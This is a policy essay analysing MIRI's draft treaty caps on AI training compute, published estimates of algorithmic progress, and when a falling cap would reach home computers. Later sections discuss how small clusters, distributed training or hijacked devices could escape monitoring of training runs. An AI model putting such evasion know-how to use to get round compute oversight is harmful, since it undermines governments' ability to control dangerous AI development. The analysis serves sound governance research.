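# When a Falling Limit on AI Training Compute Reaches Personal Computers

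## How a limit on training compute works and why it would have to fall

A limit on training compute is a legal cap on the amount of arithmetic anyone may use to build an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several proposals for a worldwide halt to more powerful AI rely on such a cap, because the most capable models have so far come from large, expensive data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Supporters admit that the cap becomes less effective as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less arithmetic. To hold ability constant, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and if they lowered it far enough, it would reach computers that people own at home.

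A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a computer corrects these numbers a little at a time using huge quantities of text, images or practice problems. Running the finished model is called inference. Developers often train a finished model further to add skills or change its behaviour, which they call post-training. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

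Hardware speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) would take one H100 about 32 years, but 10,000 of them little more than a day. Developers therefore connect chips into clusters, which inspectors can look for.

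### Why the proposals cap arithmetic

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training worldwide. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI, a Californian nonprofit, expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods, and the treaty is meant to prevent that.

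MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for limiting compute instead. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before starting it, which also makes it hard to exceed the limit by accident. Inspectors can check the figure from outside by monitoring the chips. Compute also tracks ability reasonably well, at least while methods don't change. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had reached a similar position two years earlier in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), which called for hard national and international limits. In *Keep the Future Human*, a later version of the essay, he grants that restricting the abilities of unpredictable software worldwide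 looks close to impossible, whereas compute is "much, much easier to control".

Training compute is still a loose proxy for a model's ability. A model trained with good data and algorithms can beat one that used more FLOP on worse ones, and extra computation during post-training or inference adds ability in ways that researchers understand less well. Developers use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to small training runs, to predict how well a larger run will do at guessing text it has not seen. These are of little help to MIRI because nobody can convert an error rate at guessing text into a statement like "this model can do AI research unaided", and because the curves apply only if algorithms and data quality stay fixed, while both are currently changing.

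MIRI calls the cap a gamble. The bet is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, and that any later illicit research will not reduce the compute required to 10^22 FLOP.

### The figures in MIRI's draft

| Limit | Applies to | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Advance report, on-site approval, monitoring |
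| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training, including all further training of models older than the agreement | Ban |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Ban |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Any set or network of AI chips | Registration and monitoring in a declared facility |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a little below the compute used to train near-frontier models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues did not expect models trained with less compute than this to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time. They wanted a buffer against better algorithms because MIRI imagined that the agreement would take another year or two to come into force. MIRI compares the situation to that of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff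 ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is. The coalition could authorise larger runs for uses such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

The lower figure of 10^23 FLOP for post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had put the parameters online. A treaty can't stop people from running copies of these models, but Scher and colleagues think it can stop people from training them much further.

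Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP partly to spare hobbyists. A run of that size takes sixteen H100s about a week, so no one would do one by accident, and models trained at that scale had so far seemed harmless. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit code and data for review, get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and use only techniques on an approved list.

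The cluster limit follows from the same arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones, on chips that do useful work half of the time. The two factors cancel, so each chip delivers its full 16-bit rate of 990 trillion operations per second, and sixteen chips deliver about 1.6 × 10^16. They reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Using shorter numbers does not increase the amount of training allowed, because the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full. Somebody with an unregistered cluster just under the limit could therefore reach the monitored range easily, but could reach the forbidden range only with a run of unprecedented length.

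The limit can be this low without affecting many individuals, but small clusters are harder to detect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, rates an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. Scher and colleagues remark that a few old gaming consoles would not reach it. They consider a data centre of 100,000 chips easy to find and one of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that clusters of sixteen probably cannot be monitored reliably, but the draft leaves open a cut to eight.

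The draft defines a cluster as chips that share a location, machines connected to each other at more than 25 gigabits per second (faster than home internet connections), or any chips that work on a job together over a network. In April 2026, MIRI added a second trigger of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this was meant to make it harder to hide a large run across many small sites.

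Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, also suggest a limit of roughly eight chips in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement's page *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* proposes making it illegal for individuals to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. It argues that too low a limit would hamper a few people who wanted to spend at least $270,000 on nine chips for an interesting project, while too high a limit, given how dangerous Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI to be, would kill everyone. Anyone who thinks the danger is much lower will weigh those two errors differently.

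Existing laws also use compute thresholds, but they don't ban training above them. In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's essay, one reader pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26. These thresholds are ten and a hundred times higher than the limit in MIRI's ban, and developers who cross them take on duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. If better training methods make a reporting threshold outdated, some capable models avoid these duties until legislators update it. An outdated ban is a more serious problem, because even a single model trained below the limit could be one the ban was meant to prevent.

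### Who may change the numbers

MIRI treats all its figures as first guesses, and the draft makes them easy to change. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would maintain the thresholds. It would test models trained in the monitored range to see how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute, and propose changes accordingly. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee the agency, and each member could veto what it does.

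If waiting would pose a security risk, the agency's Director-General may act alone to change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Changes to the agreement's purposes or governing bodies need a formal amendment, which requires consensus on the Council. A review conference would meet every three years.

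Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes them equally hard to tighten. If algorithms improved suddenly and the Director-General cut the cap, either government could restore the previous cap a month later by withholding its approval. The draft gives the coalition the power to lower the cap but sets no timetable for doing so, and it relies on other measures to make reductions rarely necessary.

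### The ceiling that moves downward

Earlier proposals assumed that the limit would fall. In March 2023, days after an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, Yudkowsky (2023) replied in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters and the large training runs, set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training, and "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training" algorithms. He did not say what the ceiling should be or how low it should eventually go.

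A draft treaty for a global compute cap, also from 2023, did include figures. It would have prohibited training above 10^24 FLOP, the same as MIRI's later number, and regulated training above 10^21 FLOP. Its signatories would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the prohibition threshold. The text noted that dangerous systems would take less compute to build as methods improved.

Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After one year under a fixed cap, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. After two years, it would match one that took 9 × 10^24. A cap that began safely below DeepSeek-V3's training compute would therefore permit a model of that standard within a year. To keep ability from rising, the coalition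 would have to divide the cap by three every year. It would also have to divide the size of the smallest cluster it watches by three, since a smaller cluster could now train an equally capable model in the same time.

A halt on large training runs would not by itself stop algorithmic progress. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that people could keep studying existing models and use what they learn about how the models work to invent more efficient algorithms that get around the monitoring.

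If a limit of sixteen data-centre chips keeps falling, it will eventually cover desktop computers. Scher and colleagues write that if the trend continues, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and are certain that doing so would not be morally desirable, so their draft also restricts research that makes training more efficient.

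No one knows how far the requirement could fall. One reader of the LessWrong post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough for a superintelligence, and concluded that any workable plan has to avoid depending on a limit that low. One H100 could do that much computation in about 27 hours. By MIRI's ratio, an H100 is three to ten times as fast as a home computer, so the same run would take a home computer about three to eleven days, considering speed alone.

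## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

The threefold yearly fall in MIRI's draft matches the standard historical estimate, which comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Anson Ho and several of his co-authors work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. A model's prediction error L depends on its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D. Leaving out a constant for error that no model can remove, the relation is

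L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and his co-authors let every parameter and every word of text count for slightly more each year, by a fixed percentage, and looked for the percentages that best fitted the 231 models. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two improvements multiply into a saving in compute. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its range of two to six times a year.

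The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which is false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper and concedes that correcting the assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

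### Later estimates

In December 2025 Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, published a far higher estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes some of the gains from post-training. Scher took ability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks (standard tests), and training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each of several scores, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute.

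The slopes run from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. The 60 in the title is a rounded average, weighted by how much Scher trusts each line. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score band about a week later with apparently much less, but algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another very large model, the average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16, so the median is the better number to use.

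Comparing two models directly gives an estimate that doesn't depend on fitted lines. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls at least 40-fold a year, though the newer model writes much longer answers to get its scores.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion thought the spread of slopes showed that the method was unreliable. He added that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, and that newer models get part of their score from extra computation during inference. Scher forecast that the compute needed for one score would fall 20-fold over the next year. The critic forecast about 13-fold and expected even that to overstate real progress, but neither of them defended threefold as the rate of catching up.

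Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold by another route. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, C, and assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. The constant k measures how much ability extra compute buys. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their figures were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives about six. The weak point is k, which they could estimate from only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives fourfold, and using Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold.

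| Estimate | Period or scope | Central yearly fall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pretraining | About 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | Catching up, including post-training | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho, 2026, overall judgement | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

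Ho adds that his estimate of tenfold a year might change with "the day and what I had for breakfast that morning". He also finds it hard to reconcile with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are not very different in design. The two models came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient.

### What the figures measure

Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a known ability falls. Others want to know how much the best model would improve if its developers had better methods but no more compute. Reproducing an ability is often easier than improving the best model, since developers already know the ability is achievable and can use a model that has it to write training material for a weaker one.

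Training a small model to imitate a large one, called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities for 3% of the compute. Such figures usually exclude the compute used to train the large model. Ho points out that distillation is also limited to reproducing existing abilities. A developer whose biggest run took 10^25 FLOP can use it to reproduce that model with much less compute, but not to surpass the model with another run of the same size. During a halt, distillation could therefore keep reducing the compute needed only for abilities that some model already had when the halt began. This restriction would help a great deal if the halt began before anyone had trained a dangerous model, but very little if it began afterward.

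The cost of running a model is a separate quantity from the compute needed to train it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold when it counted only open-weight models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a similar figure of 3.2-fold for a test of graduate-level science questions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the threefold fall in running cost with Epoch AI's eight-month halving time for training compute. The two rates are close, but they needn't move together. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is efficient, because a small model is cheap to run. This lowers the running cost but raises the training compute, and only training compute counts towards a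 cap.

Better data may account for more of the savings than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and evaluated them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The data gains came mostly from filtering, for example by training a classifier to pick out the web pages that help a model most.

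The newest recipe and dataset together improved on the oldest by only 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual rate. Over the whole period, that is about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold that comes from multiplying 12 by 3.7. Patel and Han think their runs may have been too small to show some of the gains.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that the size of the training run matters, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 estimate implies that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but when they removed the main innovations from a small model one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the innovations each saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold, but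 the innovations combined produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

They then trained models of several sizes with two architectures, the LSTM and the transformer. The LSTM, the standard design before 2017, reads text one word at a time. The transformer, which underlies today's language models, looks at all the preceding words at once. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

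This happens when a new method improves faster with compute than the old one. Suppose the old method's error falls in proportion to C^−a as compute C grows, and the new method's in proportion to C^−b, with b larger than a. To match an old model that took C, the new method needs compute proportional to C^(a/b). The saving therefore grows in proportion to C^(1−a/b), so it is larger in a data centre than on a laptop. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes a related problem in image recognition research, where algorithms seem to have improved more if one picks a harder target.

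Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute budgets developers actually used. They found that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold for 2017 and 352-fold for 2023, when they estimate a typical large run used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Correcting the balance between model size and training text, which also matters more in larger runs, added a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress the researchers could explain. Developers spending more compute on a few good inventions may therefore account for much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of them.

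Ho notes that none of the training runs exceeded 10^18 FLOP and that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, so the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs than transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The measured difference in slope is good evidence that scale matters, but the 88% figure is much less certain.

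The finding is somewhat reassuring about home computers, because a technique that saves a lot of compute at the frontier may save little in a much smaller run. The largest training runs now probably exceed 10^26 FLOP. By the hardware ratio in MIRI's summary, a home computer could do between 3 × 10^20 and 9 × 10^20 FLOP in a month, at least 100,000 times less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms gave perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they allow for better hardware.

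But 10^16 FLOP is tiny even for a home computer, which could finish such a run in under two minutes. A month-long run at home would use more compute than the typical large runs of 2017 and less than those of 2023. If the extrapolation is right, the transformer's benefit at that scale would be between 77-fold and 352-fold. The rate Patel and Han measured, 1.57-fold a year, is more relevant because a home computer could finish one of their largest runs in about a day. It is probably still too low as a forecast for home users, because it leaves out post-training, distillation and machine-written training data. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to absorb poor text. If so, gains from data would carry over to home computers better than gains from architecture.

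### Steady improvement and sudden jumps

The gains arrive less evenly than a yearly average suggests. The 2024 study gives the usual figure for the transformer, a 7.2-fold saving in compute, which would have taken the field about two years at that study's average rate. Gundlach and colleagues quote the same group's figure as 60-fold, so there is no agreed figure even for this well-studied change, and the saving would also depend on the scale of the training run. Most of the other changes they examined saved less than 1.5-fold each.

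Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, later brought as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Ho and a colleague estimate that the gain was equivalent to using roughly ten times as much training compute, although these models cost more to run.

A limit that falls on a fixed schedule fits this pattern poorly. Suppose regulators divide the limit by three every year, and someone then finds a method that cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. A permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model that had previously taken 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. To undo the jump, regulators would have to cut the limit at once to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. In years with little progress, the same schedule would lower the limit faster than necessary.

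A method whose advantage grows with compute can look unremarkable in a small test, so even its inventors may not realize how powerful it is until somebody tries it at scale. A ban on large training runs makes that discovery less likely, but it also means a dangerous method could go unnoticed in a published paper.

### What would continue during a halt

Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute, including legal ones, to slow algorithmic progress substantially, because a method like the transformer delivers growing savings only while developers keep increasing their compute budgets. They illustrate this with a series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern design. The series seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but it gains nothing after the first step when compared with an ordinary transformer. The 63% gain would also disappear if budgets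 stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence, in which better algorithms add nothing until someone has enough compute to use them.

Nobody has tested scale-dependence by holding compute fixed, and recent experience fits it poorly. Ho observes that abilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains that more easily than scale does. MIRI's opening cap of 10^24 FLOP would also permit supervised runs nearly 80 times larger than the typical large run of 2023 in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Scale-dependence would therefore protect a halt less at the start than after the cap had fallen a long way.

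Small experiments could continue under almost any cap, and they are enough for much useful work. For example, a researcher can filter a dataset, train a small model on it and see whether the scores improve. Patel and Han report a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI systems could do much of this testing. Filtering can only select from existing text, and it is unclear how far machine-written text can replace new material.

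Progress would probably also slow for a reason unrelated to the size of experiments. The research workforce has recently grown very fast. Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient. If the workforce stopped growing, each further doubling would take longer than the last. In a simple version of his model that ignores duplicated effort, ten years of research at a constant level would make AI about 11 times more efficient, compared with nearly 10,000 times at the earlier pace. His estimate relies more on running costs than on training costs, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap.

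AI systems could fill that gap by doing the research. MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing models. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. A halt that began after such models existed would need to control how people used them as well as how they trained new ones.

If research stayed legal but AI systems did not take it over, a yearly fall in the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 to 3 seems the most defensible guess for abilities that no model had at the start. The lower figure is close to what Patel and Han measured in small runs, and the higher is the historical average from a period when budgets and staff were both growing. Progress from copying existing models could be faster for a few years, perhaps at Scher's rates, until the copies matched the best model available.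 Neither figure allows for a jump as large as the transformer or for an entirely new method.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, cites a range of three- to 60-fold a year and concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That estimate of a few months depends heavily on the top of his range. At 60-fold a year, it would take three months for the most capable model allowed under a fixed cap to match one that initially required nearly three times the compute. At 1.5-fold, it would take two and a half years.

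## How many years until the limit reaches a home computer

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of g every year, and governments lower the limit at the same pace. After t years,

limit after t years = starting limit / g^t

For a limit on total training compute, the hardware someone needs to reach it is

number of chips = limit after t years / (chip speed × utilisation × running time)

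Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves in practice. Setting the number of chips to one and solving for t gives the date when a single home computer can reach the limit:

t = log(starting limit / output of one home computer) / log g

The examples below are arithmetic on published figures, assuming that the limits fall exactly as fast as methods improve. They aren't forecasts of what MIRI's draft treaty would do, because the draft has no timetable for lowering its limits.

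### Two worked examples

The draft's limit on unregistered chips is 16 H100-equivalents. By MIRI's ratio, a home computer has between 0.1 and 0.33 H100-equivalents, so the limit would have to fall by a factor of 48 to 160 to cover one machine. That would take 3.5 to 4.6 years if the limit falls threefold a year, or about one year if it falls 60-fold a year. A single gaming PC would then count as a covered chip cluster, which the draft requires to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors.

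The second example uses the limits on total FLOP. A fairly fast home computer, at 0.3 H100-equivalents, has a rated speed of about 3 × 10^14 operations per second. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, it does just under 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The initial limit of 10^24 FLOP, above which training runs are banned, is about 270 times higher. If it fell threefold a year, it would reach this machine's level in about five years. At the same rate, the 10^23 limit on post-training would take three years, and the 10^22 threshold for monitoring about eleven months. Three such machines running for a year could exceed the monitoring threshold even at its initial level, when the treaty takes effect.

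| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cluster limit covers one home computer | 10^24 ban | 10^23 post-training ban | 10^22 monitoring line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 9.5–12.5 years | 13.8 years | 8.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 3× | 3.5–4.6 years | 5.1 years | 3.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 10× | 1.7–2.2 years | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 20× | 1.3–1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 0.3 years |
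| 60× | 0.9–1.2 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years | 0.2 years |

### Which assumptions move the date

The date depends most on how fast the limit falls each year. Everything else enters the calculation through a logarithm, so a tenfold error in the starting limit or the computer's speed shifts the date by only 2.1 years if the limit falls threefold a year, and by less than seven months if it falls 60-fold. By contrast, the 80% interval for the yearly rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* runs from twofold to 200-fold, so the limit could reach home computers in one to eight years.

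The high rates apply only to catching up with existing models. For new abilities, a rate of 1.5 to 3 times a year is more plausible, and the limit would then reach home computers after about 5 to 14 years. If a halt began after someone had trained a dangerous model, this might take only a year or two.

Utilisation is also uncertain. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that rated speed is a theoretical maximum and that real training runs fall well short of it. MIRI's assumptions for clusters, 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would give the home computer 2.5 times the output in the example. At threefold a year, the 10^24 ban would then reach the computer in 4.3 years instead of 5.1, and the monitoring line would reach it in about three weeks instead of eleven months. If the machine ran for only a month, on the other hand, the ban would take more than seven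 years to reach it.

Faster consumer chips shorten the wait. If home computers of a given price get faster by a factor of h each year, log g in the formula becomes log(g × h). The blogger Scott Alexander says in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that the price of a given amount of chip speed falls 30% a year, which makes h about 1.4. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, estimated that algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of training to a given ability about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. Combining threefold yearly progress in methods with Alexander's figure gives about the same rate.

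Gaming cards have improved more slowly. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090, its top card of early 2025, does about 27% more 16-bit training arithmetic per second than the RTX 4090 of late 2022, or roughly 11% more a year. With threefold progress in methods, the ban would reach a home computer in about 4.6 years at that pace of hardware improvement, or 3.8 years at Alexander's pace.

Hardware progress makes a bigger difference when methods improve slowly. If methods improve 1.5-fold a year, faster hardware shortens the wait from almost 14 years to 11 at the recent rate for gaming cards, or to about 7 at Alexander's rate. If methods stopped improving, the limit could stay at 10^24 FLOP, but home computers would still reach it in about 16 years at Alexander's rate, or in more than 50 at the gaming-card rate.

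### How different a gaming card is from a data-centre chip

All these dates assume that a home computer is only three to ten times slower than an H100, but people who favour controls on AI chips describe the gap very differently. Alexander calls AI chips "very different from normal consumer hardware". He notes that an H100 costs $40,000, so a device that costs less doesn't contain one. Some readers objected to a comparison with consumer processors in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aaron Scher replied that the gap between an H100 and a top consumer graphics card is probably less than tenfold, and guessed that H100s are 3 to 300 times better than most consumer laptops at AI tasks.

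Scher is right about the speed of graphics cards. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.21 H100-equivalents, when it adds up results at the precision normally used in training. With less precise addition, it reaches twice that. The card launched at $1,999, so it offered a fifth of an H100's speed for a twentieth of the price Alexander gives. A cheap computer has no H100 inside, but it may still be fast. The two chips have comparable speeds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which games use heavily, and the H100 gets most of its advantage from circuits for the low-precision matrix arithmetic used in AI.

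A cut-off by speed could therefore cover gaming cards as well as AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their definition can include hardware built for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it for AI. They also want governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of chips above one H100-equivalent, so that nobody secretly builds a cluster from individual chips. If that threshold also fell threefold a year, it would cover the RTX 5090 in about 17 months, long before the cluster limit did.

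Alexander's description fits laptops and phones much better. A laptop at the bottom of Scher's range has about 0.003 H100-equivalents. A limit falling threefold a year would reach that laptop about four years after reaching a computer with a third of an H100's speed. MIRI's ratio of three to ten for "most consumer PC hardware" seems to describe gaming PCs, and the limit would probably take several more years to reach the typical household computer.

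Comparing chips by raw speed also leaves out memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, while the RTX 5090 has 32 and the cheaper RTX 5080 has 16. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chip stores pending corrections and running averages along with the parameter itself. A model of about two billion parameters would fill the RTX 5090, and one of about five billion would fill an H100.

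This restricts the kind of model a home user can train more than it restricts the amount of arithmetic the computer can do. Training a two-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion words or word fragments would use the whole year's 4 × 10^21 FLOP. A computer can also keep most of a larger model in cheaper, slower memory and move parts of it onto the graphics card as needed. Gwern Branwen's *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 2026 paper called *MegaTrain* on training models with more than 100 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. But a year of home computing would train a model that large on only about six billion word fragments, far too few to make good use of its size.

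### Pooling home computers

By speed alone, about 270 of the computers in the second example could together do 10^24 FLOP in a year, even with no improvement in methods. MIRI's draft already forbids this, and because it counts networked chips as one cluster, the group would have to register once it had 54 computers. But the group would be much harder to find than a data centre, so it matters whether pooling computers works.

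The main obstacle is communication. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that in ordinary training, several times a second, each chip processes some of the data, works out a small improvement to the model and shares it with the others. Adding chips increases the traffic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with present technology, even data centres could not efficiently complete a run above 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, because moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. Internet connections are about 100 to 1,000 times slower than the links inside a data centre, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* by Pluralis, a company working on decentralised training. At two bytes per parameter, an update to a two-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes, which would take more than five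 minutes to send over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

The computers can get around this by communicating less often. Each one trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and then they combine their changes. If they do this only every few hours, a five-minute delay is tolerable. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such methods make large runs harder to detect and shut down, and make it easier to split up a run to stay under a compute threshold.

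Alexander considers pooling small chips uneconomic, since delays and lack of memory make each one much less useful than its speed suggests. The largest successful decentralised run so far, he writes, reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips in different places. But the largest frontier runs probably exceed 10^26 FLOP, so 0.1% of one is at least 10^23, well inside the range MIRI's draft would monitor. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralised runs are growing about 20-fold a year. It concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. They would need only about a hundredth of frontier compute to break MIRI's ban, and one more year of growth at the same rate would give them that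 much.

The best-known estimate for home devices comes from Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for an American-Chinese deal to slow AI down. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports the proposal's estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. He argues that not even the Chinese government could use that many in secret.

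The 5 to 10% share applies to today's methods. If the compute needed for the same model fell threefold a year, the share would fall to 1.7 to 3.3% after one year and 0.02 to 0.04% after five, or 200,000 to 400,000 of every billion devices. Secrecy on that scale is quite possible, since the Conficker worm infected millions of PCs in 2008 and 2009 without their owners' consent. If the compute needed fell only 1.5-fold a year, the share after five years would still be about 1%, and Alexander's argument would be much stronger.

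The estimate also averages over machines of very different speeds. Judging by speed alone, about 27,000 gaming PCs could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is thousands of times fewer machines than 5 to 10% of the world's devices. Part of the difference must come from phones and cheap laptops, which are far slower, and part from communication losses. Frontier runs may also use well over 10^26 FLOP. Someone who recruited only people with fast graphics cards would need a much smaller share of the world's devices than Plan A's figure suggests, though certainly more than 27,000 machines.

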